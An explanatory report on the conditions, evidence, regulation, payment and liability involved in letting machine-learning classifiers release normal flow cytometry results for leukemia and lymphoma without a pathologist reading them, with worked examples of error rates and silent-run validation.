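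The patients also differ. Most women who have a smear are healthy and have no symptoms, and the FDA barred AutoPap from slides that laboratories considered high risk. Doctors usually order a leukemia and lymphoma panel because something already looks wrong, so a flow cytometry laboratory that excluded every patient with a suspicious finding might have few cases left to automate.

Suppose a flow cytometry classifier performed as well as FocalPoint did in Manchester, clearing 22% of cases and missing 3.1% of those with disease. With ARUP's caseload from late 2022, it would have cleared about 760 of the 3,464 samples, including three or four with AML. About 1 in 220 cleared samples would therefore have had AML, more than twice the corresponding rate in Manchester, because AML was more common in ARUP's samples than CIN2+ was in the smears. Over a year, about eight patients with AML would receive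 a normal report that no one had checked, not counting patients with other cancers.

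## Conditions for releasing normal flow cytometry cases unread

A flow cytometry classifier would have to do much better than FocalPoint did with smears, because no laboratory would accept sending normal reports to eight patients a year who have leukemia. ARUP Laboratories estimates that software can likely identify at least half of the normal cases at very low risk. That estimate is a starting point, but it applies to cases that a pathologist would still read. Releasing them unread would require stronger evidence, and a search found no flow cytometry study designed to provide it.

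### What would support ARUP's estimate

ARUP could test the estimate by running a finished classifier on new cases and counting how many normal and how many diseased cases it clears.

Suppose a laboratory a little smaller than ARUP reads 10,000 cases a year, of which 6,000 are normal, and its classifier clears half of the normal ones. The laboratory decides that fewer than 1 in 1,000 released reports may miss a disease. By the rule of three, showing this requires about 3,000 cleared cases in a row without a missed disease, which would take a full year of silent running. The limit would still allow up to three misses a year on average. At that rate, about one year in 12 would have six or more misses by chance.

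Three misses among 4,000 abnormal cases means a sensitivity above 99.9%. Two published classifiers fall well short of that. The first is Mayo's network for residual CLL, run without a technologist. *Machine Learning Approaches to Automated Flow Cytometry Diagnosis of Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* (Kang, Kang and colleagues, 2021) describes the second, which uses gradient-boosted trees to separate normal samples from CLL. The table applies both classifiers' published sensitivity and specificity to the invented caseload.

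| | Sensitivity | Normal cases cleared | Abnormal cases cleared | Errors per cleared case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Needed for release | 99.9% | 3,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Mayo, network alone | 97% | 3,540 | 120 | 1 in 31 |
| Kang and colleagues | 67% | 6,000 | 1,320 | 1 in 6 |

The comparison is a little unfair, since neither group designed its classifier to release cases and both trained on CLL alone. A lower threshold would catch more disease but clear fewer normal samples. But before Mayo adopted the assisted workflow, Seheult and colleagues required an NPV above 97.5%, which the network reached only with human review.

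Even if a classifier made no errors in a small test, its true error rate would remain uncertain. If 60% of ARUP's 3,464 validation cases had been normal, and a classifier had cleared half of those without an error, the true error rate could still have been as high as 1 in 350.

### Training on normal samples

A classifier used to release normal cases unread has to separate normal samples from every abnormality the panel can detect, so one trained only to find AML is not sufficient.

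One approach is to train on normal and abnormal cases together. FlowXAI does this in its first diagnostic step, which separates normal blood from B-cell lymphoma. Thrun and colleagues report an average accuracy of 94.2% on test sets of 3,899 samples, or about 226 errors per set. Even if only a tenth of those errors were missed lymphomas, more than 1 in 100 normal calls would be wrong. Thrun and colleagues were also more worried at this step about falsely diagnosing lymphoma than about missing it, because a false diagnosis has immediate consequences for the patient.

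The other approach learns the normal pattern and measures how far each new sample departs from it. In principle, this can catch a disease that was never in the training data. Mayo's newer software works roughly this way for residual CLL. Chiu and colleagues found that the software's abnormality scale separated leukemic cells from ordinary B cells with an area under the curve of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

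The evidence for whole samples is less encouraging. Thrun and colleagues arranged 9,000 samples on a map by similarity, without using the diagnoses. Only 3 of 2,998 normal samples landed in the lymphoma region, but a substantial number of lymphomas landed among the normal samples. A sample in the lymphoma region was therefore very unlikely to be normal, but a normal-looking sample could easily be a lymphoma, which is the error that unread release must avoid.

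A laboratory would probably want to use both methods and release a case only if both classified it as normal. The combination would still detect small clones poorly, because they hardly change the sample as a whole.

### A threshold for release

The release threshold would sit far below ARUP's 0.9, and everything between the two would go to a reader in the ordinary way.

An obvious choice is a point just below the lowest score of any diseased case on file. If the laboratory has *n* such cases, and new cases resemble old ones, the chance that the next diseased case scores lower still is

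1 ÷ (*n* + 1),

because each of the *n* + 1 cases is equally likely to have the lowest score. With the 113 leukemias in ARUP's validation set, the chance is about 0.9%. A laboratory with 330 AML cases a year would then clear about three of them, which uses up the whole limit on one disease. With 4,000 diseased cases of all kinds on file, the laboratory should expect to clear about one a year, and more than three in about one year out of 16.

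With this method, one clotted sample or wrong label among the 4,000 could pull the threshold so low that hardly any normal cases qualify. Someone would have to re-read the lowest-scoring diseased cases before setting the threshold. New cases may also differ from old ones, as they did for BRAVE, the breast pathology model, so the laboratory has to fix the threshold and then test it on later cases. Spies and colleagues recommend validating on the most recent data for the same reason.

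### Cases that should always have a reader

Some patients are so likely to have disease that a normal score is not reassuring. *Machine Learning Models Improve the Diagnostic Yield of Peripheral Blood Flow Cytometry* (2020) used clinical history and blood counts to predict which blood samples would be positive. Among its 626 training cases, 58% of samples from patients with prior disease were positive, compared with 21% of the rest.

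A release rule should exclude patients with an earlier diagnosis or suspicious blood counts. It should also exclude any case in which the physician has asked a specific question, such as whether a known T-cell clone is still present, because a general "normal" result wouldn't answer it. Reference laboratories often depend on clients for this information, so a case with a blank history on the request form should go to a reader.

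Exclusions make unread release safer, but they lengthen the silent run needed to show that it is safe. If they removed 40% of the normal cases in the worked example, 3,600 a year would remain eligible. Clearing half of those would give 1,800 releases a year, and the silent run would take 20 months instead of 12.

The software should also hold a case if the sample is clotted, diluted, short of cells or unlike the training data, or if the instrument has an open drift alert. The College of American Pathologists notes that many clinical laboratories don't routinely correct for differences between batches, so the data reaching the release software may not have been corrected.

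None of these checks would catch a switched tube, because a healthy person's blood looks normal even when it is labeled with a leukemia patient's name. Researchers have used machine learning to find misidentified samples in a set of more than 600,000 cases. According to *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning*, the best models did much better than ordinary delta checks. For a patient without earlier results, the laboratory could at least compare the sample's share of lymphocytes with the share in the hospital's blood count.

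Software can also fail between the cytometer and the report. Spies and colleagues recommend testing the whole path in a dummy copy of the laboratory's systems, which has helped them find unusual errors that other tests would have missed. ARUP's software already waits for all three tube files before it scores a case. Laboratories should test a release system with deliberate faults, including a missing tube, two swapped tubes and a network failure halfway through, and the system should hold the case every time.

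### A limit on misses, weighted by disease

A limit of 1 in 1,000 counts every miss equally, although some misses are far more harmful than others. Missing acute leukemia is the most harmful, and missing monoclonal B-cell lymphocytosis, a small clone of B cells in the blood, is the least. Nearly all CLL begins as such a clone, but many people with one never develop CLL, according to CAP Today's *Array of flow cytometry cases in new color atlas*.

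The laboratory could weight each missed case by disease. With invented numbers, a missed acute leukemia might count as 10 points, a missed CLL as 1 and a missed B-cell lymphocytosis as 0.1, with a limit of 3 points per 3,000 releases. Thirty missed cases of lymphocytosis would then reach the limit, and a single missed leukemia would exceed it. Physicians who treat these patients should help choose the weights, and the laboratory should fix them before it starts counting, because after a miss people will have a reason to judge it less serious.

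The weights also change how much evidence the laboratory needs. A limit of three points a year allows 0.3 missed acute leukemias a year, or 1 in 10,000 releases for a laboratory that releases 3,000 cases a year. That laboratory would need about 30,000 releases without such a miss to show that its rate is that low, which would take ten years.

The overall error rate is almost useless for rare diseases. Suppose a lymphoma turns up twice a year among the 10,000 cases and the classifier always labels it normal. If the classifier clears half of the cases it labels normal, it will clear about one of these lymphomas a year. There is a 37% chance that a year of silent running would include no such miss, so the classifier could pass the test even though it cannot detect the disease.

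The laboratory should therefore also count how many cases of each disease the classifier has correctly held back for human review. The table's figures are for a year in which the classifier cleared no cases of these diseases.

| Share of all cases | Cases in a year | Share the classifier might still be clearing (95% limit) | Time to show that it clears under 1% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.3% (AML at ARUP) | 330 | 0.9% | 11 months |
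| 1% | 100 | 3% | 3 years |
| 0.1% | 10 | 26% | 30 years |
| 0.02% | 2 | 78% | 150 years |

Using stored files can shorten these times. A laboratory can score ten years of old cases in a few days, and several laboratories can pool their rare cases. But panels and instruments change, and Seheult and colleagues expect each laboratory to need a model trained on its own data, so a pooled result might not hold for each laboratory.

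The developers could also test this indirectly by removing one disease from the training data, retraining the model and checking whether it clears cases of that disease. If they repeated this for 20 diseases and the model held back nearly every case, that would be fairly good evidence that it would also hold back a disease it had never seen. They would need to include small clones, because current alarms for unfamiliar samples mostly detect large ones.

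### A year of silent running

During the silent run, the software records which cases it would release, along with the time and the model version. The add-on trial by Simonson, Lee and Wu is a precedent, but it had only 376 cases, and a release trial would need about 10,000.

In the silent run, the readers' reports provide the labels, so a lymphoma that both the pathologist and the classifier miss will count as a correct release. A second person should re-read the 3,000 cases that the software would have released. At 10.5 minutes per case, Mayo's time for a manual CLL analysis, this would take about 525 hours, or three months of one person's time. The laboratory could also ask clients six months later whether any of these patients had since received a diagnosis.

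One miss need not end the project, though it would extend the silent run to about 19 months.

If each new version of the model needed a year of silent running, and the developers replaced it every year, the laboratory would never release any cases unread. It could run the new version on the past year's stored files, as long as nobody had used those files to train or adjust it. Spies and colleagues accept stored data for validation but still recommend checking the model on live cases. A month or two of silent running might be enough for a minor update. A new panel should require another full year of silent running.

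### Re-reading and stopping after release begins

ARUP and Mayo monitor their software by comparing its results with human results. A laboratory that releases cases unread loses this check for those cases, where it matters most. The only result on file is the classifier's own, so comparing the classifier with the filed result will always show agreement.

Reviewing a random sample would have to replace reading every releasable case. The software could send one in ten of these cases to ordinary review before the report goes out, without telling readers which ones they are. Any patient whose disease the readers found would then get a correct report. In the worked example, this means reviewing 300 cases a year.

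Such a sample won't find every miss. If the classifier cleared three diseased cases in a year, the sample would have only a 27% chance of including at least one. If a fault raised the number to 30, the chance would be 96%. The re-reading therefore protects against a serious failure, but the laboratory has to rely on the earlier testing for assurance about less frequent misses.

The laboratory also needs a written rule, set in advance, for when to stop releasing cases unread. A reasonable rule would halt all release after any missed acute leukemia, after a second miss of any kind within a year, or whenever a daily software check or drift alarm fails. Staff would then read every new case and re-read everything released since the last clean check. At 3,000 releases a year, a fault unnoticed for three weeks would leave about 170 cases to re-read. The laboratory must therefore keep enough trained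 staff to read the full caseload at short notice, which reduces the savings.

Today, a pathologist's name is on every report. With unread release, nobody has looked at the individual case, so a named pathologist should be responsible for the release process. That person would approve the threshold and the exclusions, review each month's re-reads and be able to stop release without asking anyone. Their job should not depend on meeting turnaround targets.

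### Arguments for release

The usual argument for releasing normal cases unread is that laboratories are short of staff. Zuromski and colleagues describe falling payments, rising costs and a shrinking workforce, though they give no figures. But assisted reading may relieve much of this shortage. At the speeds Chiu and colleagues measured, reading 3,000 normal cases a year would take 450 hours without assistance and 45 hours with it, so releasing them unread would save only another 45 hours. A three-tube screening panel would surely take longer to read than their single test for residual CLL, but releasing cases unread would still save less time as assisted reading gets faster.

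Releasing normal cases unread could also leave more time for abnormal ones. David Ng says that ARUP has concentrated on easy tasks that together fill much of the day. But the released cases would be the easiest. In the worked example, they make up 30% of the caseload and probably much less than 30% of the work. Managers could also use the saved time to cut staff or take on more samples instead of giving it to difficult cases, and no published study has tracked how laboratories use it.

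Meeting the proposed limit of 1 per 1,000 would not necessarily make a classifier safer than the experts. Wang and colleagues found a higher rate of major discrepancies at MD Anderson, about 3 per 1,000, but those cases were sampled from complex panels. A pathologist might miss almost nothing on the clearest half of normal cases. The double reading during the silent run would measure both error rates on the same cases, which would settle the question better than any comparison between laboratories.

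### Arguments against release

A flaw in a classifier affects every similar case at every laboratory running the same version until someone notices, whereas a tired pathologist may misread a few cases in an afternoon. Software errors are serious but easier to trace afterwards. Mayo's network takes about 12 seconds per case, so a corrected version could re-score the 3,000 cases released in a year in ten hours. Nobody could recheck a pathologist's old cases that quickly. However, someone would first have to discover the flaw, and the affected patients would still have waited for their diagnosis.

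Rare diseases are harder to guard against. FlowXAI's developers had only 202 cases of hairy cell leukemia among 19,493 samples, and they left the rarest lymphomas, including Burkitt lymphoma, out of its detailed classification. A pathologist may also go years without seeing one of these diseases, but can notice that something looks wrong without being able to name it. Rare diseases will remain an objection to releasing cases unread until tests show that the software can flag a case as abnormal even when the disease was deliberately withheld from its training.

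Readers could also lose skill. After release, normal cases would fall from 60% of what they read to 43%, and the remaining normal cases would be the confusing ones. Experienced readers would probably manage, since they would still see 3,000 normal cases a year. Trainees learn what healthy marrow looks like from plain examples, and they would see far fewer of them. The one-in-ten diversion would return some of these cases to the queue, and teaching files could supply more. It is not known whether that would be enough, because a search found no study of it in flow cytometry.

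A pathologist sometimes notices things that nobody asked about, such as a near absence of B cells or a skewed CD4 to CD8 ratio. Software can count these populations and hold a case when a count is abnormal, and it is generally better at counting cells than at diagnosis. But it checks only the findings that someone listed. The pathologist may also read the clinical history and suggest a BCR::ABL1 test when the flow result is normal. An automatically released report should at least state that no person reviewed the data and that a normal result doesn't exclude a blood cancer.

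### Removing review in stages

*Recommendations for using artificial intelligence in clinical flow cytometry* distinguishes low-risk from high-risk uses. Unread release is clearly high-risk, because nobody is left to catch a missed abnormality before the report goes out. A laboratory can work toward unread release in steps and stop at any of them.

Suppose the classifier labels three diseased cases as normal in a year. The number of patients who get a wrong report depends on who still reviews these cases. The figures below assume, for illustration, that a pathologist working without a technologist's analysis would catch 80% of them.

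| Step | Who reads a predicted-normal case | Wrong reports a year |
|---|---|---:|
| Silent running | Technologist and pathologist | As today |
| Skipping the technologist | Pathologist | 0.6 |
| Release, with one in ten diverted | Nobody, for nine cases in ten | 2.7 |

Skipping only the technologist's review, as ARUP plans, would keep much of the saving at perhaps a fifth of the risk. If pathologists came to trust this route and caught only half of the errors, the number of wrong reports would rise to 1.5, still well below 2.7. The laboratory could also show the pathologist a short, fixed set of plots for each predicted-normal case, much as the Genius system shows a gallery of cells from a smear. This would take less time than a full reading, but the laboratory would have to measure how many small clones these plots fail to show.

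ARUP's plan would also produce evidence about unread release. Each time a pathologist finds disease in a predicted-normal case, the laboratory learns of an error that unread release would have missed. If pathologists found no disease in 3,000 predicted-normal cases, the argument for unread release would be much stronger than it is now. The evidence would still be weaker than that from a silent run, because the pathologists would know what the software had predicted. ARUP could correct for that by continuing to send a random tenth of the predicted-normal cases through the technologist, unmarked, and comparing the findings from the two routes.

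If a laboratory did release cases unread, it could begin with a tenth of the eligible ones. That would be about 75 reports in the first three months, few enough for a pathologist to read each one within a day of its release.

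## Law, accreditation and payment

A laboratory that met all of these conditions would still need legal grounds to send out a flow cytometry report that no pathologist had read. As of December 2026, US federal law does not clearly forbid this for a test the laboratory developed itself. It leaves most of the decision to the laboratory's director, who is also responsible for the result. A company selling software to do this would face a stricter rule, because the FDA requires commercial leukemia and lymphoma panels to carry a statement that a pathologist or equivalent professional should interpret the results.

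### What CLIA asks of the laboratory and its director

US clinical laboratories operate under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). The CLIA regulations require a qualified person to sign tissue pathology reports and set a quota for re-reading cervical smears. They contain no equivalent rule for flow cytometry.

Under section 493.1253, a laboratory that develops a test, or changes one that the FDA has cleared, must establish the test's performance characteristics before it reports any patient's result. These include accuracy, precision, analytical sensitivity, analytical specificity, reportable range, reference intervals and any other characteristic the test needs.

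These terms suit a chemistry test better than a classifier. Analytical sensitivity is the smallest amount of a substance or cell type that a test can detect, not the share of diseased patients it identifies. A laboratory could measure analytical sensitivity by diluting leukemic cells into normal blood and still not know how many lymphomas its classifier misses. The requirements for accuracy and "any other" characteristic should cover that gap, but the regulation sets no minimum number of cases and no maximum rate of missed cancers. The worked example's limit of 1 miss per 1,000 releases is therefore much more specific than anything in CLIA.

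The director must decide whether the evidence is good enough. Under section 493.1445, the director of a laboratory that performs complex tests can delegate many tasks but remains responsible for them. The director must also ensure that clients can consult someone about what a result means for a particular patient. If a physician called about an automatically released report, a qualified person would have to open the data and read the case.

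State law may be a bigger obstacle, because states generally reserve the diagnosis of disease for licensed physicians. A laboratory could argue that "no abnormal population detected" is a test result, like a potassium level, and that the patient's own doctor makes the diagnosis. That argument is weaker for flow cytometry than for chemistry, because pathologists have always written flow cytometry reports as interpretations.

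### New York and the College of American Pathologists

New York reviews in-house tests itself and applies its rules to laboratories elsewhere that accept samples from the state, such as a national reference laboratory in Utah. According to Spies and colleagues, the state's program had issued no significant guidance on developing, validating or monitoring AI tools as of November 2024. A laboratory applying then would have had to work out what evidence the reviewers wanted.

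The College of American Pathologists inspects many US laboratories for accreditation. Its general checklist has long covered auto-verification. The director must approve its use, the laboratory must test the rules before use and after changes, and staff must be able to suspend automatic release quickly. These requirements are sensible for a classifier too, but a laboratory could meet them all with one that misses every case of a rare lymphoma.

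*Recommendations for using artificial intelligence in clinical flow cytometry* offers guidance on development and validation and includes proposals for possible regulation. The recommendations are expert advice, so a laboratory doesn't break the law by ignoring them.

### The FDA rule that a court annulled

The FDA briefly seemed set to oversee in-house classifiers directly. On May 6, 2024, it issued a rule that added "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory" to its definition of diagnostic products. Under the rule, the FDA would have regulated laboratory-developed tests as medical devices, phasing in its requirements from May 2025.

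A federal court in Texas annulled the rule on March 31, 2025. The FDA removed the ten words on September 19 (*Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur*, 2025). The agency did not appeal, according to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025). AABB, an association for blood banking and related fields, had joined a coalition against the rule. It argued that the rule could burden laboratories financially, stifle innovation and compromise patient care.

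However, the FDA itself estimates that dropping the rule will save about $1.4 billion a year but forgo benefits worth about $3.7 billion. Both estimates are very uncertain and their ranges overlap, so the rule might have cost more than it was worth. They also cover all laboratory-developed tests, so they don't show the effect on flow cytometry.

The court found that the rule exceeded the FDA's authority, so the agency could not simply decide to start enforcing the same requirements. The ruling was therefore broader than a return to "enforcement discretion", which is how the trade magazine CLP describes the outcome. Under that earlier policy, the FDA claimed authority over these tests but usually did not use it.

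This leaves CLIA, state law and the accrediting body as the main checks on a classifier that a laboratory writes and uses on its own patients' samples. The position is less certain if the laboratory licenses the software to others, because it would then be distributing a product, and the arguments that protect a laboratory's own testing service would be much harder to make.

Under the 2024 rule, since annulled, the FDA had planned to let tests approved by New York State skip FDA review before use, which is why Spies and colleagues call the state's program a "safe harbor". The annulment removed the need for this exemption, but laboratories still need New York's approval to test samples from the state.

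### When analysis software is a medical device

Software that helps physicians make decisions is exempt from device regulation only if it meets four criteria, which the FDA explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance dates from January 29, 2026, and replaces a version issued earlier that month. It isn't binding, but it shows how the agency reads the law.

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern from a device that acquires signals.
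2. It works with medical information about a patient, such as a finished laboratory result, or with other medical information, such as a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's judgment and does not replace or direct it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendation independently.

A flow cytometry classifier almost certainly fails the first criterion, because the FDA counts a "photometric response generated by an assay and instrument" as a signal, which would cover a cytometer's light measurements. Pozdnyakova reached the same conclusion from the FDA's 2022 guidance.

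Review by a pathologist does not change this. It may help satisfy the third and fourth criteria, but software has to meet all four to be exempt. The table applies the guidance to several uses of software in a flow cytometry laboratory. The FDA has not ruled on these examples.

| Software | Input | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent flag for acute leukemia | Cytometer data | Device, and the task is probably too time-critical for the fourth criterion |
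| Cell labels that a technologist corrects | Cytometer data | Device |
| Suggested add-on panel, based on the first tubes | Cytometer data | Device |
| Draft summary of a pathologist's written findings | Text | Probably not a focus of FDA oversight if the pathologist revises and approves it |
| Release of normal cases unread | Cytometer data | Device that also replaces the physician's judgment |

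Whether a classifier counts as a device matters most to companies. The guidance covers which software counts as a device but not what other requirements then apply, so it doesn't settle whether the FDA could regulate a classifier separately from the in-house test it belongs to. The Texas ruling makes that less likely, but a laboratory planning to release cases without human review would be wise to ask the FDA first.

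### What the FDA has cleared

The FDA's rule for commercial leukemia and lymphoma panels is section 864.7010, which eCFR's *Flow cytometric test system for hematopoietic neoplasms* reproduces. It describes these panels as an aid to diagnosis or monitoring and places them in class II, the middle of the FDA's three risk classes. To get clearance, a manufacturer must submit:

- accuracy data from samples that represent the patients and diseases the test is for;
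- precision data from at least three sites, two of them outside the company;
- results from at least three lots of reagent;
- a dilution series from clinical samples, to show how little disease the test can detect;
- detailed documentation of any software.

The manufacturer must also give clear examples of normal and abnormal patterns and of how to gate them. The labeling must say that a pathologist or equivalent professional should interpret the results along with other clinical and laboratory findings.

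That statement would make it very hard to clear a product under this section for releasing results unread. A company would probably have to ask the FDA to create a new category with its own conditions. Beckman Coulter's ClearLLab reagents entered the market this way in 2017, through the FDA's process for new types of device. But ClearLLab's intended use, as reproduced by Innolitics, also states that a pathologist or equivalent professional should confirm the interpretation.

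The labeling rule binds the manufacturer. A laboratory that bought a cleared panel and released normal results without human review would be using the panel outside its instructions. Under CLIA, that would be a change to the test, and the laboratory would need to establish the performance of the changed test itself.

The two automated assays that Pozdnyakova lists perform a much simpler task. One of the cleared products, BD's Multitest 6-color reagent, is used to count T, B and natural killer cells and two subsets of T cells (FDA, *BD MULTITEST 6-COLOR TBNK REAGENT, MODEL 644611*). ClearLLab's newer ten-color panels fall under both the rule for automated cell counters and the rule for leukemia and lymphoma tests (FDA, *DxFLEX Flow Cytometer; ClearLLab 10C Panels*).

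### The BD OneFlow clearance

On November 10, 2026, Waters Corporation (2026) announced FDA clearance of two BD OneFlow tests for B-cell non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a group that includes CLL. They are the first OneFlow tests cleared in the US, and Waters plans to sell them there from spring 2027. One is a general screening tube for lymphoid cells. The other adds markers that help distinguish B-cell cancers, including CD23, CD200 and CD43.

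Waters says the tests eliminate 95% of manual steps. That figure comes from an internal comparison between the OneFlow tubes and liquid antibodies, so it concerns stain preparation. The laboratory also gets fixed staining protocols and ready-made analysis templates. Waters does not claim in the announcement that software interprets the result. BD Biosciences' European instructions for the same two tubes say that a pathologist or equivalent professional should interpret it. BD's trial record for a similar panel, available through Veeva, describes interpreting flow cytometry data as requiring a high level of expertise and training.

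The clearance could still make automation easier. Laboratories using the same antibodies, dyes and protocols would produce more comparable data, so developers could train and test a classifier across many sites, which would help most with rare lymphomas.

Waters reports a sensitivity of 96.3% and a specificity of 98.2% for CLL, based on an internal clinical study. At that sensitivity, the test would miss about 1 in 27 patients with the disease. The announcement doesn't give the number of patients, so readers can't tell how precise these figures are. Still, the figures suggest that a cleared test can have a sensitivity well below the 99.9% needed in the worked example to release results without human review.

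### In-house tests and AI in the European Union

The EU's in vitro diagnostics regulation of 2017 allows health institutions to make and use their own tests without the full approval process. The test must still meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements. The institution needs a suitable quality system, and it can't transfer the test to another legal entity. From December 31, 2030, it must also justify why no equivalent commercial product meets its patients' needs. A hospital could therefore build a classifier for its own laboratory but could not share it with a legally separate hospital under this exemption.

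Commercial software that diagnoses cancer falls in class C, the second-highest of four risk classes. An independent organization, called a notified body, must assess it before it is sold. The regulation covers the product, while national law determines who may sign a laboratory diagnosis.

The EU's AI Act adds duties. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical product, or a safety component of one, and needs a notified body's assessment. Commercial classifiers for leukemia and lymphoma would therefore be high-risk. An in-house classifier doesn't need that assessment, so on a plain reading it would not be high-risk under this rule.

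Article 14 of the Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article does not require a person to approve each result, although it does require two people to confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems. The legislators could therefore have required case-by-case checks for other systems too. A laboratory could argue that random re-reading, drift alarms and a stop rule amount to effective oversight. A regulator might reasonably reply that nobody can override a report after the laboratory has released it.

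The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to medical products from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2, 2028, at the latest. A laboratory choosing a product now should check the Act's consolidated text for the date in force.

### How unread release would affect payment

US laboratories bill for flow cytometry under two sets of codes, one for staining the sample and running the cytometer and one for interpreting the results. The interpretation fee depends on the number of markers.

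| Billing code | Service |
|---|---|
| 88184 | First marker, technical work only |
| 88185 | Each additional marker, technical work only |
| 88187 | Interpretation, 2 to 8 markers |
| 88188 | Interpretation, 9 to 15 markers |
| 88189 | Interpretation, 16 or more markers |

The OneFlow screening tube has 12 different markers, so its interpretation would fall under the middle code. The second tube adds five more, which would move the case to the highest code.

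Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, pays for the interpretation as a physician's service. Its rules require a physician to perform the service personally for the individual patient. If software released a normal report and no physician read the case, the laboratory could still bill for the technical work but not for the interpretation.

The lost fees could easily exceed the savings. Suppose, using invented figures, the interpretation fee is $75 and a pathologist spends five minutes on each normal case. Releasing 3,000 cases a year unread would save 250 hours of the pathologist's time and forgo $225,000 in fees, or $900 for every hour saved. A laboratory short of pathologists might accept this if the alternative was turning samples away, but most would have a strong financial reason to keep a pathologist reading these cases.

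The payment rules favor keeping a pathologist on every case, but this protects patients only if the pathologist really reads the case. A pathologist who approves hundreds of predicted-normal reports after a glance at each would preserve the fee and most of the time savings but add little safety. The rules do not measure how carefully the pathologist looks.

The effect would be smaller where a laboratory doesn't bill insurers for each interpretation. Reference laboratories often charge the hospitals that send them samples, and a hospital might accept an unread normal report at a lower price. An insurer or health system that pays a fixed sum for all of a patient's care would have more to gain from the release of unread reports than a pathologist paid per case.

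### Who is answerable for a miss

When a pathologist signs a report that misses a leukemia, the patient can sue the pathologist for negligence and usually the laboratory or hospital as well. The central question is whether a reasonably careful pathologist would have found the disease. Using a classifier doesn't remove the pathologist's duty to take reasonable care. A pathologist who accepted a wrong "normal" score would have trouble blaming the software if the abnormal cells were clearly visible on the plots.

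If a laboratory releases results that no one has read, a claim would probably focus on the decision to automate. The patient's lawyers could ask how many cases the laboratory tested, whether it knew of similar misses and why it chose that threshold. The director who approved the system would be an obvious target. Good records of the silent run would help the defense, but they would also show that the laboratory had expected to miss a certain number of cancers each year. US courts have had few chances to decide how a jury should treat such evidence.

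When a laboratory discovers that it missed a finding in a reported result, CLIA requires it to promptly tell whoever ordered the test, issue a corrected report and keep both versions. For serious violations, the government can revoke a laboratory's certificate, which can bar its owner and director from running any laboratory for two years.

If the laboratory bought the classifier, the manufacturer might share the blame for a defect, but it would have a good defense if the labeling called for a pathologist's interpretation and the laboratory had skipped it. A change of ownership can make it harder to tell who the manufacturer is. For example, Waters has acquired the BD business behind OneFlow, but BD remains the legal manufacturer until the regulatory transfers are complete. If the laboratory wrote the classifier itself, no outside company would share the cost.

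A revised EU product liability directive will give patients another way to seek compensation. It covers software placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. A patient harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless, but must still prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes an organization that develops a product for its own use, so a hospital that built its own classifier could face such a claim.
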